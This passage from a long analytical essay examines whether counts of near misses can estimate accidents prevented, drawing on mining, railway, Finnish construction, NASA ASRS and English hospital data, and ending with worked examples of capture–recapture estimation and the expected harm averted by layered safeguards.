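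The results looked more like a pyramid when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total workdays lost or restricted. After controlling for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had none. Mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines with 1 to 16 days had no higher odds than mines with none. However, Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several and seeing where the effect changed, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

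The events without injury are the near misses in this study, and there are surprisingly few of them. Heinrich's pyramid has about ten no-injury accidents for every injury, but the mining data have nearly five lost-time injuries for every event without injury. This is because mines must report an event that hurts nobody only if it is on a short list: a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes, an explosion of gas or dust, a flood, a roof fall, a failed hoist, miners trapped for half an hour or more, and a few others. A miner who slips but isn't hurt is not in the data. About three quarters of the 22,140 events were falls of rock from the roof or from the face, the wall that miners are cutting. Yorio and Moore note that these could easily have killed someone.

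The study shows that very dangerous near misses slightly predict deaths, but it gives no evidence about the slips and dropped wrenches that make up much of a typical factory's near-miss count. Even the small remaining effect might partly reflect the type of mine, because the model controls for hours worked but not for whether a mine is underground. A mine with many roof falls is almost certainly underground, since an open gravel pit has no roof to fall in.

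*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up from the same federal institute, also concludes, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine in the next year. It only slightly strengthens the case for using such records to identify risky mines, because it draws on the same regulator's databases.

### From prediction to prevention

Beyond prediction, Yorio and Moore conclude that mines able to reduce their less severe incidents can reduce the chance of a death, and that a decline "of an unknown proportion should be expected". This may well be true, but their analysis can't show it. They did not compare mines that cut their near misses with similar mines that didn't, and they did not examine whether the incidents and the deaths had the same causes. In the ISHN interview, Yorio named common causes as an important subject for future research.

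For example, a mine under weak rock might have many roof falls and a high risk of deaths. If the company bolts the roof more securely, both should decline. If it keeps miners out from under unsupported rock, deaths will decline but the roof will fall as often as before. If it seals off tunnels that hardly anyone uses, it will report fewer roof falls but prevent almost no deaths. The correlation between roof falls and deaths is the same before each of these changes, so the company cannot use it to estimate how many deaths a drop in roof falls prevents.

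Long-run national figures have the same limitation. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Wright quotes, cites American statistics in which the injury rate fell by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. The book presents this as only partial success. Wright finds it rather impressive, which is reasonable because the two rates clearly fell together. But better machines, or a move from heavy industry to office work, could lower both rates without one decline causing the other. The gap between the two declines is also larger than it looks, because 33 out of every 100 serious cases remained, compared with the 20 that would have remained after an 80% fall.

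Manuele quotes a 2004 bulletin by DNV, a risk-management firm. In DNV's experience, companies that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but their rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it is weak evidence against the prevention claim, though it comes from a firm that helped companies prevent accidents.

### Comparing causes on the railways

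A more direct test of the common-cause premise is to work out the causes of near misses and serious accidents and compare them. Heinrich tried this. According to Wright, he assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents, and his chart shows much the same mix of causes for major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. (Some writers attach the figure 50,000 to the pyramid, and it more likely comes from this analysis than from a misplaced zero.) He seems to have assigned all the causes himself, he gave little detail about how, and the analysis disappeared from later editions. The 1980 edition rejects the idea that frequent accidents and severe ones have the same causes. Petersen and Roos prepared that edition from the earlier ones, so the change was probably theirs.

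*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared accidents and near misses at one British railway company. For a comparison of this kind in her thesis, Wright collected 240 incidents involving train drivers: 17 that killed or injured someone, 25 that only damaged property, and 198 near misses. She read each report and assigned causes from a list of 21 that included inattention, fatigue, poor maintenance and faulty procedures. An incident could have several causes, and she assigned 750 in all.

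If near misses and injuries have the same causes, each cause should make up about the same share of the total at every level of severity. Wright found no significant difference for 18 of the 21 causes. The other three each made up a larger share of the causes of injuries than of near misses: poor training, faulty procedures and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have no rule or routine for the situation. Wright called this qualified support for the common-cause premise.

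"Qualified" is the right word, because with only 17 injury incidents the test could miss large differences. By a rough calculation, a cause that made up a tenth of the total for near misses would have had to make up more than a fifth for injuries for the test to detect the difference. Failing to find a difference in such a small sample does not show that the causes are the same.

The quality of the investigations also varied with the severity of the incident, as Wright acknowledges. All 17 injury incidents had gone to a formal inquiry, in which a panel of managers and a union representative questioned witnesses and studied technical evidence. Most of the near misses came from two other sources. Some were brief reports by a driver's manager after the driver passed a red signal, often based on a dozen lines written by the driver. Drivers had good reason to write as little as possible, because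 three such incidents would end their driving duties. The others were confidential reports that drivers volunteered and Wright followed up with interviews. She found an average of 4.6 causes for each injury incident and 2.9 for each near miss.

Wright compared shares of the total rather than raw numbers to allow for this, but that only partly solves the problem. Any investigator will notice that a driver misread a signal, but only a thorough one will discover that his training was poor. Two of the three differences, in training and procedures, are what we would expect if some events were investigated less thoroughly than others, so the causes may have been more alike than the results suggest.

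*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) covered only signals passed at danger on Dutch railways, so it avoided mixing different kinds of incident. It found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

### Opposite trends in Finland

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, used Finnish statistics for 1977 to 1991 to compare the rate of fatal accidents with the rate of non-fatal ones and with measures of economic activity, treating construction and manufacturing separately. Fatal and non-fatal accident rates moved in opposite directions, and in construction the relationship was statistically significant. The fatality rate in construction rose as the volume of building work fell. Saloniemi and Oksanen took this as support for the view that different types of accident have different causes.

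Wright objects that they never looked at causes. Their data covered accident rates, working hours, unemployment and cubic metres of building, none of which shows why an accident happened. Her objection is sound, because the two roofing firms show that deaths and minor falls can move in opposite directions even if every fall has the same cause. Still, opposite trends would make minor accidents unreliable for estimating deaths, whatever the causes were.

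Reporting might explain part of the result. If builders fear for their jobs in a slump and report fewer minor accidents, the official rate falls even though building sites are no safer. Deaths are harder to hide, so the fatality rate doesn't fall with it. Saloniemi and Oksanen themselves warn that the way accident statistics are produced affects the non-fatal figures.

But changes in reporting alone would leave the fatality rate flat, and in construction it rose, so something else must have pushed it up. A slump may shift work, for example, from new buildings to the repair of old roofs, which would change the combined ratio as it did in the factory with a corridor and a crane. This is a guess, and 15 years of data is too little to distinguish it from the other possibilities.

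Time off work can also be a misleading measure of severity. Wright recounts that in the Finnish data, unskilled workers had twice the accident risk of carpenters, but carpenters had more accidents that kept them off work for a month or longer. Saloniemi and Oksanen suggest that carpenters may have been able to afford longer sick leave.

*Statistics 2005-2006*, from the Finnish trade union federation SAK, reports that Finland's accident rate across all industries halved between 1980 and 1996 and then levelled off, and that fatal accidents followed the same pattern. So fatal and non-fatal accidents can decline together over decades while moving in opposite directions within one industry over a business cycle. Short-run movements like those in construction matter most when judging a safety programme after a year or two.

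Another Finnish study did look at causes. According to Wright, Salminen and colleagues (1992) used a list of 14 contributing factors to compare 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious but non-fatal ones. They found a statistically significant difference and concluded that the causes differed. Yet most factors had similar shares in both groups. Tools made up 14% of the factors in fatal accidents and 15% in non-fatal ones, and the largest gap was in work habits, at 11% and 17%. The British and Finnish researchers found fairly similar patterns but drew opposite conclusions.

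### How broadly to describe a cause

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same cause. If causes are described broadly enough, nearly all accidents share them. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of non-fatal injuries and 94% of fatal ones, and unsafe acts contributed to 93% and 97%. He uses these figures to show that accidents have several causes. The similar percentages for fatal and non-fatal injuries are weak evidence for the common-cause premise, because almost any accident involves an unsafe act and a hazardous condition.

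Minor and serious injuries share fewer causes when the causes are described more narrowly. In the national figures from the 1980 edition, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of the lesser injuries. A company that studied only its minor injuries would therefore learn almost nothing about electrocution.

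Wright would answer that electricity is a type of accident, not a cause. The cause is whatever led someone to touch a live wire, perhaps poor training, which may also explain the strained backs. She makes the same objection to a study by Lozada-Larsen and Laughery, who found that workers at an oil company's site in Texas had been doing much the same things before major and minor injuries. For instance, taking apart or assembling equipment preceded 29% of major injuries and 28% of minor ones.

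Her distinction is useful for an investigator who wants to know why things go wrong, but it matters less for estimating prevented deaths. Even if the same poor training leads to both back strains and electrocutions, the company still has to know which hazards its near misses involved, because a back strain could not have become an electrocution. In *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, Krause (2010) lists separate assumptions behind the pyramid, including that injuries of different severity have the same underlying causes and that all minor injuries have the same potential to be serious. In the back strain example, the first assumption could be true even though the second is false.

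### Serious injuries and high energy

Manuele makes the strongest case against the common-cause premise. In his experience, many serious injuries are one-off events with several complex causes, and records of past incidents rarely contain anything similar. If so, a company can study its minor incidents for years without finding the combination of causes that leads to a death.

His example is a plant that produced a toxic gas with no colour or smell. The detection and alarm system was old and often leaked gas. An auditor recommended a better system, but the managers declined to buy one and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Workers were supposed to test the air before entering the area, but supervisors let them skip the test. One day the detector and the alarm both failed, and a worker who had not tested the air went in and died.

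As Manuele points out, minor injuries would have given no warning of this death. But the system leaked, maintenance staff could not keep up with the repair calls, and people went in without testing, all of which were warnings. A plant that recorded each untested entry and each faulty alarm as a near miss would have had a long list of relevant warnings. The example is therefore a rather weak argument against tracking near misses with the same gas, though it is a good argument against relying on cuts and bruises.

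Manuele has also argued elsewhere that safety professionals lack in-depth knowledge of what causes rare, serious incidents, and he found most investigation reports inadequate on causes. With such poor reports, it is hard to tell whether serious accidents have distinct causes or whether investigators missed the shared ones.

Manuele makes an exception for accidents that involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or electrical contact, where frequent accidents may predict severe ones. A forklift that clips a shelf, for example, has enough energy to crush a person. On this view, a company should sort its near misses by how much energy they involved and give the most attention to those that could have killed someone.

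The mining results fit this fairly well. Disabling injuries and events without injury, most of which were falls of rock, still predicted deaths after the controls were applied. The ordinary injuries in between, such as those that put somebody off work for a week, did not. Yorio and Moore speculate that disabling injuries and events without injury have more causes in common with deaths. This pattern makes sense if the energy of an event matters and not the injury it causes.

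Wright describes a blood transfusion study that points to the same conclusion. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) compared the causes of near misses and actual events in 371 reports, and graded the near misses by how much harm they could have done. They found no significant difference in causes where the actual or potential harm was serious, or where it was minor and temporary, but they did find one among events with no ill effects. But they used a very strict threshold for significance, so they could easily have missed a real difference in the more serious groups.

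Someone also has to decide which near misses could have been serious, and people are not very good at this. The railway reporting scheme that Wright helped to develop asked drivers what might have happened, and according to their answers, a third of the incidents could have been fatal. Wright thinks some drivers exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and others imagined every possible failure happening together.

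### One hazard at a time

Chemical plants show why the type of hazard matters. Wright cites a 1993 study by Tinline and a colleague that found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and accidental chemical releases, either within companies or between them. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all the lost-time injuries had nothing to do with the chemical process. People hurt themselves walking around the site and using the stairs. A plant could halve those injuries by installing better handrails without reducing its risk of an explosion.

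Hale therefore proposed a separate pyramid for each type of event. Falls on stairs would have one, with stumbles at the bottom and broken necks at the top, and chemical releases would have another. In 2015 Linda Bellamy, a safety researcher in the Netherlands, similarly argued that studying ordinary workplace accidents can help prevent major disasters if the comparison stays within one type of hazard. For example, staff at a plant can learn something about large valve leaks by studying small ones, but not by studying sprained ankles.

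Bellamy worked with an unusually large collection of Dutch accident investigations. According to *The use of the STORYBUILDER database* (Bellamy, 2018), the Dutch developed a model for occupational accidents in 2003 and a separate one for releases of hazardous substances in 2008.

Restricting the premise to incidents of the same type would explain much of the conflicting evidence. The British railway study looked only at incidents involving train drivers, and the Dutch study only at signals passed at danger. Both found similar causes. The chemical plant data showed no connection between accidents on stairs and gas leaks. The Finnish statistics combined all kinds of building site accidents and showed no clear pattern.

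One objection to the restriction is that a poor safety climate or a heavy workload may contribute to many types of accident at once, as *Overcoming Imbalanced Safety Data Using Extended Accident Triangle* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2024) suggests. This could plausibly happen at the plant with the toxic gas, where cutting the maintenance staff by a third would probably lead to loose handrails as well as faulty alarms. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) frames the premise in a way that fits this view, as the idea that similar networks of influencing factors may contribute to both near misses and accidents. But if such influences were strong, plants with more injuries on the stairs should also have had more chemical releases, and the 1993 study found little sign of that.

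Bellamy's condition doesn't specify how narrow a type of hazard should be. Hale did not say whether two events are similar because people were doing the same job or because the same thing went wrong, and Wright notes that nobody can test Hale's pyramids until someone decides which definition to use. Even a rough sorting would change the factory manager's report. If 600 of the 660 caught events were slips and 60 involved the crane, the slips are evidence about bad falls on the factory floor, and only the 60 are evidence about deaths under the crane.

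## Whether reports of near misses track the events themselves

Sorting the 660 caught events by hazard still leaves the factory manager with only those that somebody noticed and reported. The reporting premise holds that when this number changes, the events themselves have changed with it. But the number of reports depends on more than the events:

reports = events × chance of detection × chance of reporting

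The chance of reporting is the chance that someone who detects an event reports it. The reporting intensity is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of reporting.

Suppose a workshop has 1,000 hazardous events in a year. Staff notice half of them and report a fifth of those they notice, so the reporting intensity is 10% and the manager receives 100 reports. The company then fixes some hazards, and events fall to 800 the next year. It also stops disciplining people who report their own mistakes. Staff still notice half the events but now report half of those, so the reporting intensity rises to 25% and the manager receives 200 reports.

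Suppose near misses in a workshop fall by a fifth in a year while reports of them double. A manager who counts each report as an accident prevented will claim twice as much success as the year before, and one who counts each report as a sign of danger will think the workshop has become twice as dangerous. Both are wrong, but they can't tell from the report totals alone, because the number of reports per near miss may also have changed. The same doubling would mean that near misses had doubled if that number had stayed the same, or halved if it had quadrupled.

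Detection can change too, sometimes because a safeguard has improved. A hospital pharmacy that starts scanning barcodes will catch wrong doses that nobody used to notice, and each one will be recorded as a new near miss.

A fall in reports is ambiguous in the same way. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a drop in military aircrews' reports from 688 in one fiscal year to a projected 543 in the next. The writer finds this disappointing and suggests that crews may have flown less, tired of paperwork or failed to see the point of the programme, but doesn't know which. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* also records a decline, among American charter operators, but treats it as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though the foundation plans to check for "reporting fatigue". Its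 *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) had already acknowledged that lower participation might be part of the reason monthly reports had fallen from 210 to 146.

### How NASA's reporting system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected voluntary reports from American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers for 50 years. NASA runs it with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

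NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the reporting system's newsletter, traces the system to a crash on 1 December 1974. TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in cloud when the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

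The case is a strong argument for sharing near misses, but we can't use it to estimate how often such a misunderstanding ends in a crash. Investigators learned of the United flight because they were looking into the TWA accident, and other crews may have made the same mistake and landed safely without mentioning it to anyone.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, but it also punishes pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as a neutral third party, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976.

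According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reports a violation, such as straying into restricted airspace, to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule.

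Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes telephone a reporter to clarify a detail. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip with the reporter's name and address as proof of filing. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart or a broken navigation aid, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order anyone to act on it.

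These rules affect which events people report. A pilot who enters restricted airspace with no other aircraft for miles has a strong reason to file, because the report protects against a penalty. A pilot who has a frightening encounter with another aircraft but breaks no rule doesn't have that reason. If the FAA got better at catching violations, more pilots would presumably file to protect themselves, even if they broke no more rules than before.

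One event can also produce more than one report. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2019) gives the number of reports the system has received since the early 1980s. In fiscal year 1990, analysts turned 34,362 reports into 27,763 records, so about a fifth of the reports apparently described events that someone else had also reported. The number of reports could rise simply because both pilots in a cockpit began to file instead of one.

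### Why intake grew

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. According to the anniversary newsletter, it generally received more than 10,000 a month by April 2026, and NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) gives a total of 11,992 for that June. If reports tracked events, close calls would have become at least 25 times as common. The factory manager, who divides reports by a fixed number, would conclude that the system now prevents 25 times as many accidents.

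| Year | Reports to ASRS | Changes at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 39,694 | NASA announces online filing in November |
| 2008 | 50,405 | Second full year of online filing |
| 2009 | 48,986 | Copies of controllers' reports from a new programme start to arrive in November |
| 2010 | 58,683 | First full year of those copies |
| 2014 | 90,100 | |
| 2019 | 107,879 | |
| 2020 | 65,656 | The pandemic cuts the number of flights |
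| 2023 | 106,087 | |

Less flying explains the sudden drops in reports. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, which Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, attributes to the reduction in flying. Earlier drops fit this explanation. Monthly reports fell from 473 in July 1981 to 164 in September, after most US air traffic controllers went on strike. They also fell from 3,720 in August 2001 to 2,514 in September, when the government grounded flights after the terrorist attacks.

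Growth in air traffic explains much less of the increase in reports. ASRS intake rose twelvefold between fiscal years 1983 and 1990, from 2,815 to 34,362, while air travel grew far more slowly. More recently, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that passenger numbers on US airlines rose 2.4%, from 746 million in 2013 to 764 million in 2014. Reports to ASRS rose 11.5% over the same year. Passenger numbers are an imperfect measure of exposure because private pilots also file reports, but private flying would have had to grow enormously to account for the difference.

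Online filing probably accounts for some of the rise. Until late 2006, people had to mail their reports to California (AINonline, *ASRS Reports Can Be Filed Electronically*, 2006). The number of reports increased by 15% in the first full year after the change and by 27% over two years. It then fell slightly in 2009 before more than doubling over the next ten years, so easier filing can't explain the whole rise.

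Most reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now come through airlines. Many airlines run their own reporting programmes and, if they have a suitable data link, forward their employees' reports to ASRS. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to justify collecting these data, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 (85%), and individuals would file 18,660 online and 240 on paper.

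Individuals now send NASA little more than half as many reports as it received in 1990, when everything came by post. All of the net growth since then has come through the airlines. Some of the reports that airlines forward replace ones that pilots would once have posted themselves, and others are reports that airlines used to keep in their own files. When an airline sets up a data link, NASA can receive thousands of extra reports without any change in what happens on the airline's flights.

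A programme for air traffic controllers had a similar effect on a smaller scale. In 2008 the FAA began to introduce the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which lets controllers report their own errors without punishment, and in November 2009 NASA began to process copies of these reports. Rosenkrans reports in *Voluntary Revelations* (2012) that controllers' share of ASRS intake jumped from about 1% to about 10%. The copies numbered 8,474 in 2010, about 7,600 more than in the last weeks of 2009, and this increase accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in total intake between those years. Controllers' share rose because of the new programme, not because they were making ten times as many mistakes. By June 2026 it was back below 4%, which is not evidence that they had become much safer.

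American airlines had no passenger deaths in any year from 2010 to 2014, while annual reports to ASRS rose by more than half. This is consistent with reports preventing accidents, but equally consistent with airlines forwarding more of their files during a safe period.

The FAA advises that ASRS data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends" because some people don't know about the system and different groups in aviation have very different motives for filing. The reports are also subjective. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. NASA warns users of its public archive, *ASRS Database Online*, that it doesn't verify the accounts. Counts of records in that archive also depend on which reports analysts choose to include.

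NASA makes no estimate of the accidents ASRS has prevented. Its anniversary newsletter, which has every reason to celebrate, calls the number "unknowable".

### What the reports are good for

The case for ASRS rests on the hazards it finds. Hooey's 2021 presentation describes a complaint that LED lights set into a runway were so bright they spoiled pilots' night vision just before touchdown. NASA passed the complaint on, and the airport worked with air traffic control to test different settings, asking pilots for their opinions after landing. The pilots agreed on a dimmer setting, which the airport made the default.

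The airport could check the complaint and fix the problem cheaply without knowing how many pilots the lights had dazzled. NASA also credits ASRS with helping to bring about much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties and conversation during critical phases of flight. Such claims are harder to assess because many people and several accidents contributed to those rules.

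The number of alerts does not track the number of reports. NASA issued an average of about 156 alerts a year from 2014 to 2023, and it issued 160 in 2020, when the number of reports fell by 39%. New hazards created by the pandemic may have kept the number of alerts up. But many reports repeat a known problem, such as a confusing taxiway, and add less than the first report of it. Charles Billings, who helped to design ASRS, thought its value lay in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events".

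### High reporting in hospitals

Hospital managers and regulators want to know whether a hospital with many incident reports is dangerous or just open about its mistakes. England has a great deal of data on this question because its hospitals sent incident reports to a national database for years. The health regulator used reporting rates to help judge each hospital's safety.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million incident reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm. Staff reported 66,931 incidents between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million a year by 2013, mostly because hospitals were joining the system and staff were getting used to it.

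For 2011, Howell and colleagues compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The correlation was -0.01, so a trust's reporting rate gave almost no indication of whether its death rate was high or low. Patient satisfaction and staffing levels did not predict the overall reporting rate either.

Reports may still contain information about safety. The death rate is a poor measure of safe care, because most patients who die in hospital would have died anyway. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between the adjusted death rate and avoidable deaths. Comparing reports with death rates could therefore easily fail to show a real relationship between reports and preventable harm.

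In the staff survey, employees' answers about whether they had seen an incident in the previous month had no significant correlation with their trust's reporting rate. The rate was higher where staff said that the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them what had changed as a result (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). It was lower where they said that the trust punished people involved in incidents (-0.18). Reporting rates were therefore more closely related to how staff said trusts treated reports and the people involved than to how many employees said they had seen an incident.

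These correlations are weak, though. Even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates between trusts, so openness leaves most of the difference unexplained. A typical trust also had only about 400 survey responses. Howell and colleagues write that trusts with more reports had fewer negligence claims, but that relationship is not statistically significant in their tables.

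Reports of actual harm may be more informative than the total number of reports. Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm, but not significantly fewer reports overall. Better staffing could have made patients safer, or busy doctors could classify harm differently. The especially large share of harmless incidents in pharmacies' reports is also ambiguous. Howell and colleagues suggest that either pharmacists check prescriptions very closely or more near misses happen in pharmacies.

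*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of punishment and lack of feedback discouraged staff from reporting. English family doctors reported only 8,383 incidents in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice, according to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*. Practices see so many patients in a year that such a low count is much more likely to reflect unreported errors than safe care.

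But high reporting isn't always a healthy sign. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a survey in Jeddah, found that nurses who had reported more than 21 events tended to rate safety culture lower than nurses who had reported none. Perhaps they worked in more dangerous units, or perhaps reporting so many problems and seeing little change had made them pessimistic. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

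Most harmful events in hospitals never enter incident reporting systems. Howell and colleagues cite a comparison of incident reports with patients' case notes in one English hospital, which found that the reports captured only 5% of the errors that caused harm. A US government investigation put the figure at 14% for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. If staff go from reporting 5% of events to reporting 10%, the count doubles even if the number of events stays the same.

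### Estimating the events nobody reported

If reporting intensity can change so much, a manager who wants to know whether events are falling has to measure it or use a method that doesn't depend on it. The easiest correction, dividing reports by exposure, accounts for changes in traffic, working hours or admissions, but not for changes in reporting intensity. If the workshop's employees worked the same number of hours in both years, reports per hour doubled, as the raw count did, while events per hour fell by a fifth.

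Automatic recording doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. At an air traffic facility near Dallas, managers received bonuses for low numbers of controller errors. AINonline (2008) reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 the managers misclassified 62 events, mostly by blaming the pilots or recording that nothing had gone wrong. The FAA planned to introduce software that would automatically detect when two aircraft came too close together.

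The FAA recorded 1,234 errors by controllers in fiscal year 2009 and 1,887 in 2010, an increase of 53%. It attributed most of this to better reporting, including the new programme for controllers. However, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) points out that errors also rose by 39%, from 353 to 489, at high-altitude control centres, where detection had been automatic for years. It concludes that at least part of the increase was real.

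By their figures, the high-altitude centres account for 136 of the 653 additional errors. Another 147 were landings in southern California that the FAA had allowed under a special waiver before reclassifying them as errors. The other facilities had the remaining 370, an increase of 42% on their 881 the year before. This is almost the same as the increase at the centres, so better reporting may have contributed very little.

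The comparison is rough, because aircraft near airports and aircraft at high altitude may have different problems. The auditors also found that the FAA had become stricter about how pilots repeat instructions back to controllers, and that better replay tools made errors easier to confirm. Both changes could have raised the count even at the centres. Still, an agency needs evidence to dismiss a rise in near misses as the result of more open reporting, just as it would to claim that danger had increased.

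People still have to decide what an automatic alert means. FAA staff investigated only alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. In 2011 senior officials also reclassified 157 runway events at Charlotte as non-events, on the grounds that nobody had been in danger. Without that decision, the annual error count would have risen by 9% instead of staying flat. A recording also helps only if someone analyses it, as became clear after the 2025 midair collision in Washington.

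Where no machine records events, auditors can observe a random sample of shifts. Suppose they observe 5% of the workshop's shifts in the second year and see 40 hazardous events, of which staff report 10. They would correctly estimate 800 events for the year and a reporting intensity of 25%. But with only 40 events in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the year's total runs from roughly 550 to 1,100. This includes the previous year's 1,000, so the auditors could not conclude that events had fallen. Observing a quarter of all shifts in both years would give them a reasonable chance of detecting the change, but would require ten times as many shifts in total.

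Similarly, hospitals have doctors or nurses read a sample of patients' records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* describes this as the method researchers consider most useful for estimating how often care harms patients, though it is slow and expensive. It also misses whatever nobody wrote down, which is a serious problem for near misses because harmless slips often go unrecorded. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* explores the cheaper option of searching the data hospitals already collect on every admission. In aviation, NASA's *Agency information collection activities* (2000) proposed to measure safety by surveying pilots and others, so that the figures would not depend on who chose to file a report.

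A manager with two separate reporting systems can also estimate the total from their overlap. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose the workshop has a supervisors' log with 200 events and a confidential box with 160, and 40 events appear in both. The log contains 40 of the 160 events in the box, or a quarter. If it contains a quarter of all events as well, there must be 800 in total. In general,

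estimated events = events in the first system × events in the second ÷ events in both

The estimate is 200 × 160 ÷ 40 = 800 events. The calculation works only if the manager can tell when two reports describe the same event, and if an event in one system is as likely as any other to appear in the second.

The second condition often fails. Suppose 100 of the 800 events are conspicuous, such as a collapsed shelf, so each system captures 80 of them. The other 700 are minor, and few people report them. If the log and the box still contain 200 and 160 events, about 78 will appear in both, because both systems capture so many of the conspicuous ones. The estimate drops to about 410, roughly half the true number.

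The estimate will be too high if people report to one system instead of the other. If workers who have used the box don't also tell a supervisor, only 20 events might appear in both systems, and the estimate would double to 1,600. Air traffic controllers seem to have made this kind of choice. They sent 1,689 reports directly to ASRS in 2006, but only 56 in 2011, when they had their own programme.

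The federal auditors found that about half of the event reports in the controllers' confidential programme described events missing from the FAA's official database. If that database also missed half of all controller errors, the 1,887 errors recorded in 2010 would imply a true total of nearly 3,800. This estimate is crude, partly because the confidential reports covered other hazards as well as errors. Controllers may also have used the programme especially for events that their managers hadn't noticed, which would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if both systems mainly captured the most obvious errors.

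## Estimating how likely each near miss was to become an accident

Even a perfect record of every hazardous event would not tell the factory manager how much harm the programme averted. A slipping crane load is more likely to injure someone than a stumble on the stairs, and the injuries are usually worse. Adding up a separate probability for each event allows for the first difference. To allow for the second, the manager multiplies each probability by a loss:

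harm averted = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N

Here pᵢ is again the conditional probability of harm, and Lᵢ is the loss the i-th event would have caused if it had ended badly. The losses must all be in the same unit, such as deaths. A guardrail that stops a fall with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one worker averts 0.001 expected deaths. A valve that stops a gas leak with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion that kills 20 people averts 0.002, twice as many, even though the leak was ten times less likely to end badly.

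Without a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents, analysts have to work out a probability for each event. Nuclear regulators calculate it from a model of the plant, and road safety researchers estimate it from how narrowly vehicles missed each other.

### Which safeguard to imagine away

Suppose the doctors at a hospital write 1,000 prescriptions a year with a dangerously high dose. A pharmacist checks every prescription and misses 10% of these errors. A nurse then checks the prescriptions the pharmacist has passed and misses 20% of the remaining errors. A bedside alarm alerts staff in time to prevent harm in half of the cases where the patient still gets the drug. If the three safeguards work independently, the pharmacist catches 900 errors, the nurse catches 80 of the remaining 100, and the alarm catches 10 of the last 20, so 10 patients are harmed.

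The pharmacist caught 900 errors and prevented harm to 90 patients, because the nurse and the alarm would have stopped the other 810 errors. Without the pharmacist, the nurse would miss 200 of the 1,000 errors and the alarm would miss 100 of those, so the number of patients harmed would rise from 10 to 100. The formula gives the same answer because each of the 900 errors had a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of causing harm, and 900 × 0.1 = 90.

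| Safeguard | Errors caught | Patients saved, if the other two safeguards remain | Patients saved, if it were the only safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 900 | 90 | 900 |
| Nurse | 80 | 40 | 800 |
| Alarm | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Sum | 990 | 140 | 2,200 |

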